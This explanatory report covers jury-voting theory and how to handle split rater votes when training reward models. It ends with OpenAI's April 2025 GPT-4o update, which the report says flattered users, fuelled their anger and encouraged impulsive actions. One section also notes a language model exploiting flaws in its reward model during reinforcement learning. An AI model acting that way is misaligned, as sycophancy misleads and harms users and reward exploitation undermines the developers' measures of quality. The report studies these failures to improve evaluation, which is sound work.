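By the same calculation, in the panel of five raters who are each right 80% of the time, a decisive rater who has noticed a flaw should still approve the answer if β, the risk from bad items relative to good ones, is below 64. Unanimity is the best rule for this panel only if β is at least 64, so honest voting is an equilibrium wherever unanimity is the best rule. Strategic voting is therefore mainly a danger for a developer who requires unanimity when the stakes don't justify it. At a β of 1, strategic raters under unanimity would accept 11% of bad answers and reject 37% of good ones, while honest raters would accept 0.03% and reject 67%. Under majority rule, both error rates would be 5.8%.

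### The jar experiment

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six. Subjects voted on which of two jars their group had been assigned, rather than on a defendant's guilt. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Before voting, each subject saw one ball drawn from the group's jar, which matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, the group chose red (the equivalent of a conviction) only if everyone voted red. Under majority rule, the choice with more votes won. Some groups voted straight away, while others first held a non-binding straw poll whose result everyone could see.

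Without a straw poll, many subjects voted against their own signal under unanimity. In groups of three, those who saw a blue ball voted red 36% of the time, close to the predicted 31%. In groups of six, they did so 48% of the time. The theory predicts an increase with group size, but a larger one, to 65%. Subjects voted against a blue signal much less often under majority rule.

The theory did worse at predicting the groups' verdicts. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts for groups of six. The shortfall in red votes helps to explain this. If jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and those with innocent signals do so at the observed rate of 48% rather than the predicted 65%, a unanimous jury of six convicts an innocent defendant 6.5% of the time instead of 19%. A unanimous jury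 of three, whose members with innocent signals voted guilty 36% of the time, would convict an innocent defendant 17% of the time. On this calculation, the larger jury convicts innocent defendants less often, contrary to the theory.

Under unanimity, careless voting also makes a larger jury more likely to acquit, because one stray vote to acquit decides the case and six people are more likely than three to cast one. Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually but not always choose the better option and expect the same of others.

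Unanimity still made wrongful convictions rarer, which is the usual reason for requiring it. But a developer who calculated its error rates by assuming honest votes would have greatly overestimated the protection it gives.

### What discussion changes

Jurors in a real trial talk before they vote, which the basic model leaves out. If people with the same aim tell one another what they know, nobody has to guess what the other votes imply. Feddersen himself says in the Kellogg Insight article that the voting rule shouldn't matter once there is no private information left. In the jar experiment, the straw poll let subjects share their signals. Most voted in the poll for the colour they had seen, then took its result into account in the binding vote.

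Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with and without free discussion. They also varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, in the direction the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. The subjects mostly sent their messages to the whole group and revealed their private information.

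This is good evidence that the choice of threshold matters less when a panel can talk, but it may overstate how well discussion would work for raters. A laboratory subject can convey everything they know in a few words ("I saw blue"), whereas a rater who finds an answer subtly misleading may struggle to explain why. Discussion also takes time, so raters who earn a fixed fee per item have a reason to keep it short. And when people discuss an item before voting, their errors are no longer independent. The same problem arises when graders argue until they agree.

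### Coughlan's defence of unanimity

The basic model also treats every split jury as an acquittal. In most American criminal trials, the jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, after which the prosecutor may retry the case. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) extended the model separately to allow mistrials and to allow limited communication. In each case, Coughlan identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

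The possibility of a mistrial gives each juror a second way to be decisive. One vote to acquit prevents a conviction when the others all vote guilty, and one vote to convict prevents an acquittal when the others all vote innocent. A juror can therefore no longer assume that a decisive vote means everyone else thinks the defendant guilty. Blocking a conviction also does less harm than it would without mistrials, because it leads to another trial instead of setting a possibly guilty person free.

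We can check this with the jury of three and 70% signals, assuming that a new jury hears the case after every mistrial until one reaches a unanimous verdict. If everyone votes honestly, the eventual verdict is right 93% of the time. If a juror has an innocent signal and the other two have voted guilty, joining them gives a verdict that is right with probability 70%, whereas forcing a mistrial leads to one that is right with probability 93%. Voting innocent is therefore better as long as a new trial is less than about a twelfth as bad as a wrong verdict. If the other two have voted innocent, the juror agrees with them and has no reason to force another trial.

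Requiring unanimity is much more accurate than majority rule with three jurors, which is right only 78% of the time. But 63% of three-person juries fail to agree, so an average case needs 2.7 juries, or about eight jurors in total. A single majority vote by nine jurors would be right 90% of the time, so unanimity's advantage is smaller when the total number of jurors is similar. With six jurors per panel, the eventual verdict is right more than 99% of the time, but reaching it takes more than eight juries on average.

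Coughlan's jury uses the symmetrical kind of rule described earlier, and a developer could do the same by sending every split vote to a new panel. This makes sense when the split came from independent errors. If the item is confusing or has no clear right answer, the next panel will probably split too.

Real mistrials also often end without a retrial. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) cites an estimate that only 32% of mistrials from deadlocked juries lead to a trial before a new jury, while nearly as many end in a plea agreement and 22% in dismissal. Whether honest voting is an equilibrium depends on what jurors expect to happen after they disagree, so a developer who uses split verdicts would need a clear procedure for handling them.

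### Do people reason like this?

Feddersen calls the theory an abstract mathematical model, "not a claim about how people actually reason", and doesn't think it shows that courts should abandon unanimity. Margolis (2001) goes further in *Pivotal Voting*, arguing that the result requires conditions that real group decisions are unlikely ever to meet. Margolis (2002) complains in *Pivotal voting and the emperor's new clothes* that one can prove anything with sufficiently implausible assumptions.

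The laboratory evidence gives some support to the sceptics. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, used a voting experiment to test whether subjects work out what a decisive vote implies. Between 50% and 80% failed to vote as they should in theory, depending on the feedback they received. Most had trouble drawing conclusions from an event they had to imagine, and did better when the event had actually happened. The 2012 working paper also reports that neither experience nor hints about being decisive removed the mistake.

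Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, compared people voting one after another with people voting at the same time and found a similar divide. Subjects used earlier votes they could see, but didn't reliably use the information implied by their own vote being decisive. Ward's results in *Essays in Experimental Economics* are more favourable to the theory. Many subjects behaved as if they understood its logic in several variations of the jury game, but they largely failed in another, perhaps because it required them to learn something from other people's counterintuitive strategies.

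These findings are compatible with the jar experiment. A third or a half of votes could go against the signal because some people reason strategically while others always vote honestly. Some subjects may also have understood only roughly that a group that must be unanimous never reaches agreement unless people give way. The error rates depend on how people vote, not why, but the reason matters for predicting what they will do on a new task.

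Davenport and Winet found a different reason for changing votes near a threshold. They studied 1,960 criminal juries in Louisiana, which at the time needed ten of twelve votes to convict or acquit. Fewer than 1% of the juries finished with nine votes to convict, while 17% finished with exactly ten. We would expect some bunching at ten even if every juror who switched was honestly persuaded, because a jury with nine votes has a reason to keep talking and one with ten can stop. So the counts alone don't prove that jurors gave in to avoid a deadlock.

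Davenport and Winet's experiments are more telling. In one, 261 participants decided whether to punish another participant for selfish behaviour. Those whose vote could tip the group into punishment were more likely to vote for it, even when the information about other people's votes was the same. A larger experiment with 1,633 participants repeated the result, and the decisive voters also rated the target as more deserving of punishment. Being able to tip the group into an acquittal had no such effect. Davenport and Winet conclude that people dislike being responsible for their group's failure to decide, an explanation that does not require voters to infer what the others know.

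### When raters might do the same

The strategic argument can be applied to a safety panel that releases an AI's answer only if all five raters approve it. One rater thinks the answer may contain dangerous advice but isn't sure. The rater reasons that objecting changes the outcome only if the other four found nothing wrong, in which case the doubt is probably mistaken, and so approves. Two raters who noticed the same flaw could both reason this way and let the answer through.

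Several conditions would have to hold. The rater must know the rule and the default outcome, which somebody labelling items from an online queue may not. They must also care about the verdict on this particular item and weigh the two kinds of mistake roughly as the argument assumes. A rater who only wants to finish quickly has no reason to think about whether their vote is decisive, and one who wants a certain verdict regardless of its merits is a different problem. The rater must also have some idea of how the others vote and believe that those who approved the answer read it carefully and independently, because four approvals from colleagues who barely read it are weak evidence.

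Most large-scale labelling probably fails at least one of these tests. A small group of experts could pass them all if they meet regularly, know that one objection blocks a release, and respect one another's judgement. Such panels tend to handle the decisions for which developers most want the protection of unanimity.

Showing raters the running tally would make the problem worse. People find the inference hard when they have to imagine the other votes, but it becomes easy when they can see four approvals. The last rater may also feel responsible for holding everyone up. One-at-a-time review that stops at the first objection has the same weakness even when the votes are hidden, because a rater who knows they are fifth knows that four others have approved.

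Developers can avoid much of this by asking each rater for their own judgement, hiding the other votes and the rater's place in the sequence, and applying the threshold afterwards. Where raters have to know the rule, a developer could test whether it affects them by giving comparable panels the same items with known flaws. Some panels would be told that a majority decides, and others that one objection is enough to block an item. If raters who have the same information object less often under unanimity, the developer can't use their error rates under majority rule to predict how the stricter rule will perform.

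## Preference data for reward models: what to do with split votes

Strategic voting is probably rare in large-scale labelling, so the more pressing problem is how to handle disagreement among honest raters. A developer who collects only one vote per pair can't see whether a second rater would have disagreed. A developer who collects several can record the majority's choice as the label, keep every vote, or drop the pairs that split.

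### A 60/40 split under each treatment

The formula given earlier for the chance that a rater prefers response A is the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives every item a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. If each strength is e raised to the item's score, the chance depends only on d, the gap between the two scores:

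$$\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss that is large when the model gave a low probability to a vote that somebody cast. If a share s of the raters chose A, the loss for the pair is

$$L(d)=-s\ln\sigma(d)-(1-s)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − s, so the pair stops changing the scores once the predicted probability σ(d) equals the vote share s.

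In the earlier example of a 3–2 split, keeping every vote sets s to 0.6, so the gap settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A majority label sets s to 1, as if the vote had been 5–0. When the scores start out equal, the majority label pushes them apart five times as hard as the vote share does (a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.1). The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap stops growing only when training ends or other pairs pull the scores back.

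But a reward model doesn't learn each pair separately. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer answer in thousands of similar pairs, and the model learns a single reward gap for all of them. That gap depends on the share of labels that favour the longer answer. The table assumes that raters vote independently.

| Treatment | Votes bought per pair | Labels favouring the longer answer | Gap learned |
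|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of five | 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| All five votes kept | 5 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Splits dropped (only 5–0 votes kept) | 5 | 88% | 2.03 |

One vote per pair gives the same gap as five, because the single votes still divide 60/40 across the whole set. The result is noisier for a given number of pairs, but the developer can spend the savings on more pairs. (It also leaves each label in one person's hands, which matters if that person wants to steer the reward.)

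Dropping split votes exaggerates the preference most. About 9% of panels happen to be unanimous, and most of those favour the longer answer, so the model learns a gap five times as large as the one matching public opinion. Keeping only unanimous panels of n raters always makes the gap n times as large. A developer who drops split votes to avoid taking sides on a matter of taste can therefore make the model favour the majority's preference more strongly.

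If the question has a correct answer and the 40% are mistaken, the larger gap is an advantage. How to treat split votes therefore depends on whether they come from error or from differences in taste.

### From a reward gap to the model's behaviour

A gap of 0.405 is modest, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a near-certainty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full reward for a response y is

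$$R(y)=r(y)-b\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) is the probability after training, and b is the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages varied responses and keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model has seen. The policy that maximises this reward on average multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

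$$e^{d/b}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either response. With a gap of 0.405 and b = 1, the trained model favours A by 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' split. With b = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model almost never gives the response that 40% of raters preferred. A gap of 0.77, from majority labels, would give odds of about 2,100 to 1 at the same b.

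Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.05 in their main runs. At that strength, even the vote-share gap would produce odds of about 3,300 to 1 at the optimum, though real training can stop well short of it. But a weaker penalty did let their models move much further. For one reward model, the average of the logarithm in the formula rose from 3.8 at a strength of 0.10 to 19.0 at 0.05.

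Keeping every vote therefore isn't enough to preserve a minority preference. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models and a separate language model on each. For every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score A above B should match the share of raters who prefer A. In the 60/40 example, three of five equally weighted reward models would score A higher. A developer who picked one of the five language models at random for each request would then show A 60% of the time, even if each language model always gave the response its reward model scored higher.

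Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will tolerate. Matching the raters' vote shares exactly can be computationally intractable, but their practical method came closer to those shares than the best possible single reward model that always picks a winner. However, the developer must pay to train and run several language models.

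### OpenAI's summary comparisons

OpenAI's summarization project is old for the field, but its report describes the raters' disagreements in detail. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, usually with one vote on each so that they could cover more pairs. To measure agreement, they drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Two raters chose the same summary about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the set of summaries they had checked most, so carelessness among the raters doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

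Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the most we could expect from two extra votes. If 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time. These rates would be the same whether the other 17% made a mistake or had different tastes, so a developer can't use them to tell which kind of disagreement they have.

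Discussion raised agreement far more. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on those they had discussed. Some of that gain may have come from one person pointing out an invented detail the other had missed, and some from one person giving in to the other.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing the less reliable labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Raters had recorded their confidence in each choice. Low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either. A rater who is right 60% of the time still provides some information, and a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can learn from it as long as the errors aren't systematic.

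Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to test agreement more directly. Some pairs had many votes, including one that split 11–11 and one that split 22–0. They trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture that followed the spread of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. On 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on the mixture was the most accurate and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

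They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Agreement in the training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
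| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that preference pairs with a range of agreement levels are better training data than pairs with maximum agreement. They argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that such pairs mainly train a reward model to recognise obvious faults. The results for coherence and relevance fit this explanation. So do their tests of summarisers trained with each reward model, in which the mixed set did best and the lowest-agreement set did worst.

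The correlations support the mixture less than that conclusion suggests. Averaged over the four qualities, the mixed and highest-agreement models tie at 0.57, and the random set does better than both at 0.63. On factual consistency, the quality most likely to have a correct answer, the highest-agreement model is far ahead of the mixed one. With only 2,000 pairs per model and a single task, the safest conclusion is that a reward model learns very little from evenly split pairs alone. The Bradley–Terry loss would lead us to expect this, because the loss for a 50/50 vote is lowest when both outputs get the same reward.

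### NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

NVIDIA took a much stricter approach. For its *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored chatbot responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 raters, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two. For each response, the team kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most. They then removed any pair of responses where the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the data. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all the ratings collected.

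Reported agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the last step. These figures are weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Some of this increase comes from choosing which votes to count. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, for example, at least three of them must give the same answer. A developer who keeps only the three most similar votes would then report perfect agreement, even though the votes were random.

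The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but NVIDIA's next dataset shows that it can still be large. The same raters had also said which response in each pair they preferred, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports an agreement of 0.489 for the raw votes. Keeping the three most similar votes and removing the 10% of pairs with widely spread votes raised it to 0.843. Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The whole increase of 0.389 came from removing votes and pairs, since the raters made no new judgments.

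For the helpfulness ratings, we can't fully separate real improvements from selection in the total increase of 0.326. The last 0.085 came from selection, because that step only removed responses. The first 0.241 combines real improvements, such as clearer guidelines for difficult cases, with the effects of keeping the three closest ratings and removing raters who often disagreed with others.

In the earlier stage, agreement on complexity rose from 0.293 to 0.416 and agreement on verbosity from 0.342 to 0.536. These increases suggest that the clearer guidelines helped, unless the team also chose the three closest ratings partly on those qualities. The final filter was based only on helpfulness, and agreement on complexity barely changed (from 0.416 to 0.427). Selection could still account for most of the rise in agreement on helpfulness.

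Keeping only the three closest votes out of five can also hide a split. Suppose five raters give 1, 2, 2, −2 and −3. Three prefer the second response and two strongly prefer the first, but only 1, 2 and 2 are kept, so the pair enters the training set as an undisputed win for the second response. The three remaining votes point the same way for every pair used in training. Votes on both sides that were no more than two points apart could only be −1s and 1s, which average to nearly zero, and the team removed such pairs. A pair with three raters therefore needs unanimous agreement on the direction, but a pair with five can have two dissenters.

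This matters little if the outlying votes are careless, and Wang and colleagues had good reason to suspect that many were. Their results were also strong. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But the responses, guidelines and checks also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison can't show how much the filtering contributed.

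NVIDIA kept the approach for a dataset more than four times as large, with over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report an agreement of 0.890 for the dataset's 40,476 pairs. They attribute it to strict recruitment and quality control and to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. A developer comparing datasets by such figures should ask for the agreement among all votes before filtering.

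### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed every individual HelpSteer2 rating, including those NVIDIA had left out, and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They counted a pair as split if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

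To find out why annotators disagreed, three of the researchers examined 50 split pairs from each dataset. They could assign several causes to the same pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref splits and 44% of the HelpSteer2 splits. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and factual errors and other defects to 14% and 24%. In about a fifth of cases, the request was ambiguous and each response answered a reasonable interpretation.

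Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the splits reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. If so, it is wrong to treat most of them as noise. But a defect in a response contributed to almost a quarter of the splits in the HelpSteer2 sample, and the rater who noticed it may have been right. A developer who asks raters for a short reason with each vote could send disputes over facts to adjudication and keep the vote shares for disputes over style. NVIDIA already collects such reasons with its preference data.

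### The default outcome in reward training

A developer who drops a split pair might reason that the panel has reached no verdict, so training should leave the model's behaviour as it was. A gap of zero in the formula above would do this, because it multiplies the starting odds by one.

Dropping a pair removes it from the loss but doesn't set its reward gap to zero. The reward model still has to score similar responses when the language model produces them, and it will do so using what it learned from other pairs. If longer answers won most of the undisputed pairs, it will probably prefer the longer answer in disputed ones too.

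Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. They tested whether small reward gaps could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model, which was trained on preference votes with splits excluded, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. This is worse than guessing and means that the model's reward gaps tended to be larger on the disputed pairs than on the others.

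Zhang and colleagues also trained their own reward models, including one that predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. Its average score gap was 1.57 points on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 on all split pairs, and 1.34 on the pairs with the strongest disagreement, which is 85% of the gap for agreed pairs. The model, which was trained on combined ratings, separated the two responses nearly as much when the raters were divided as when they agreed.

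Keeping every vote didn't help identify disputed pairs either. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the MultiPref votes scored 0.438 on this task, slightly below the 0.458 of one trained on majority labels. It was less confident even on pairs where the raters had agreed, giving the chosen response an average probability of 67% instead of 79%. The gap of 0.405 in the 60/40 example assumes that the reward model can predict from the text how people will split. When it can't, training on every vote lowers its confidence on all pairs.

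A reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average is somewhat better at detecting disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the full set of votes, and it scored 0.615 for detection on MultiPref while choosing the preferred response as often as the ordinary models did. It is still a weak detector, but a developer could use it to find likely disputes without paying for extra votes on every pair.

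One result seems to support the idea that dropping split votes preserves a model's starting behaviour. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings by direct preference optimisation, handling disagreement in five ways. The table shows the average change in toxicity after training, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

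| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

The models trained only on full agreement stayed close to where they started, but probably for lack of data. Raters used a five-point scale and gave different ratings to about 85% of the responses, so full agreement left roughly 260 of the 1,761 responses to learn from. Keeping every rating provided 5,475. The fairest comparison is between the average and the majority, which each provide one rating per response. Averaging reduced toxicity considerably more, perhaps because it retains part of a minority's concern. (Whether one person's concern should decide a harm label is a separate problem.)

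So dropping split votes leaves the starting behaviour in place only if the remaining data are too few, or too different, to affect it. The evidence against the idea that dropping them preserves this behaviour is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues measured reward gaps rather than the behaviour of language models trained on those rewards. A developer could test the idea by training a model only on unanimous pairs, then comparing how often it and the starting model give each kind of response to the omitted prompts.

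A developer who wants the reward model to favour neither response in a split pair should keep the pair and label it as a tie. With s = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on the pair pulls them together. The reward model may not generalise this well to new pairs, but the training data will at least include the default the developer intended.

### Does filtering help?

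*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the treatments on the same votes. It describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters judged which response in each pair was more engaging. Meta trained one reward model on unanimous pairs only, one on every vote, and one on a single random vote per pair. It tested all three on unanimous pairs and on pairs labelled by one random vote.

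| Training votes | Accuracy on random votes | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Every vote | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The choice of training votes made almost no difference. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, gave similar results. One random vote worked as well as three, with a third as many ratings. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, which fits Gooding and Mansoor's result for factual consistency.

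These accuracies depend only on which response gets the higher score, so they can hide differences in the size of the gap between the scores. In the 60/40 example, all four treatments favour the same response but by different amounts, and the size of the gap determines how far reinforcement learning pushes the language model.

Fang, Han and colleagues measured that difference in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) by training Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels. Accuracy was mixed. When trained on MultiPref, the majority-label model did better on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but worse on PPE-P, another test of preference predictions (57.1% against 59.3%). Vote shares produced smaller gaps and usually more realistic probabilities. On PPE-P, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority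 labels, which is worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by always predicting 50%.

The effect on trained language models was more serious. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models only to pick the best of several responses, both kinds did about equally well. But during reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse because it learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Another reward model judged the responses in these tests, so it would be useful to check the result with human judges. The tests still suggest that overconfident labels cause most harm when a developer optimises hard against a reward model trained on them.

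Fang and colleagues' reward model predicts the average and spread of each response's reward. They found that selecting responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises responses with a wide spread, gave better results than selecting by a higher quantile. If the spread reflects disagreement among raters, this resembles a supermajority rule, because a response has to score well with most raters rather than on average.

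Other recent results are more favourable to filtering, though the filters use criteria other than human votes. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected pairs with a large difference in predicted reward and obtained more accurate reward models and better-aligned language models in tests with three open models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that checks existing labels with two reward models and reverses those that appear wrong instead of dropping them. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. These methods may work well because they correct mistakes, whereas a filter based on split votes also removes differences in taste.

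*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) tested a strict consensus rule with AI evaluators. Training on only 1,871 examples on which the evaluators agreed worked well for a Mistral model, but a stronger Llama model did not improve on one of the main benchmarks. The filtering also made responses slightly less varied, as we might expect if it removes pairs in which each answer has its own supporters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests the milder option of giving less weight to votes from inconsistent raters and to items that produce inconsistent answers.

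The case for strict agreement is stronger in testing than in training. A training set can contain many noisy labels and still teach the right pattern, but noise in a test makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. In Meta's comparison, training improved accuracy on unanimous pairs by about four points but barely changed it on randomly chosen single votes, so a developer who tested only on single votes might have concluded that the training had failed. Years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had kept low-confidence labels for training but used only high-confidence ones to decide which reward model was best.

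Zhang and colleagues also recommend high-agreement pairs for general tests, because automated tests otherwise penalise a model for reasonable choices, such as asking what an ambiguous request means. But a test with only unanimous pairs can't detect overconfidence about matters of taste. To detect that, the developer needs a second test made of split pairs, with the vote shares as the correct answers.

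## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when many raters reward the same fault

Developers can see from a split vote that raters disagree, but when most raters like a fault, they agree, so no method of handling splits will reveal it. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, caused the model to flatter users.

### What OpenAI changed and what it knew

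OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

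OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's responses. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

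Before the launch, offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

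### More votes for flattery

Each ChatGPT user rates replies to their own messages, whereas members of a panel all judge the same response. Training then combines the users' ratings. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI had many votes, but more votes don't correct a preference that most users share. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a better, more honest one, a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen users will favor the flattering one 98% of the time.

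A higher agreement threshold doesn't solve the problem of many raters rewarding the same fault. A very large panel that required a two-thirds majority would reject flattery that 60% of people like but accept flattery that 75% like. It would also reject an honest improvement with 60% support.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest answer 0.5 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1 higher. The two then cancel when the thumbs signal has a third of the total weight. With the penalty strength of 0.05 from the summarisation project, and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, raising that weight from 30% to 37% raises the share of flattering answers from 27% to 75%. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

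Who rates the answers may matter more than how many raters there are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters partly reward answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do, because an outside rater is less likely to share the user's particular misconception. A developer could test this conjecture by asking outsiders to rate a sample of the same conversations.

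The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on those ratings whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers were judging something different, so their few objections deserved more weight than a simple count would give them.

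### What a testers' veto would have cost

If one tester's unease had been enough to block a release, the GPT-4o update would not have gone out. But that rule would also have applied to every other launch. If ten testers each objected to 40% of bad updates and 10% of good ones, independently of one another, the rule would block about 99% of the bad updates and 65% of the good ones.

| Objections needed to stop a launch | Bad updates stopped | Good updates stopped |
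|---|---|---|
| 1 (a veto) | 99% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 26% |
| 3 | 83% | 7% |

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If all five had been good, a veto would have stopped about three. In this example, a veto is better than requiring two objections only if β, the risk from bad updates relative to good ones, is above about 10.

The real numbers could be better or worse. We can't estimate the testers' rate of false alarms because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. But a developer can delay a launch without abandoning it. Users would have kept the previous GPT-4o in the meantime, and it worked well enough for OpenAI to return to it. Waiting while someone built a test for the suspected fault would have been a much smaller loss than giving up a good update. A developer could therefore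 let a single tester delay a launch but require several to cancel it.

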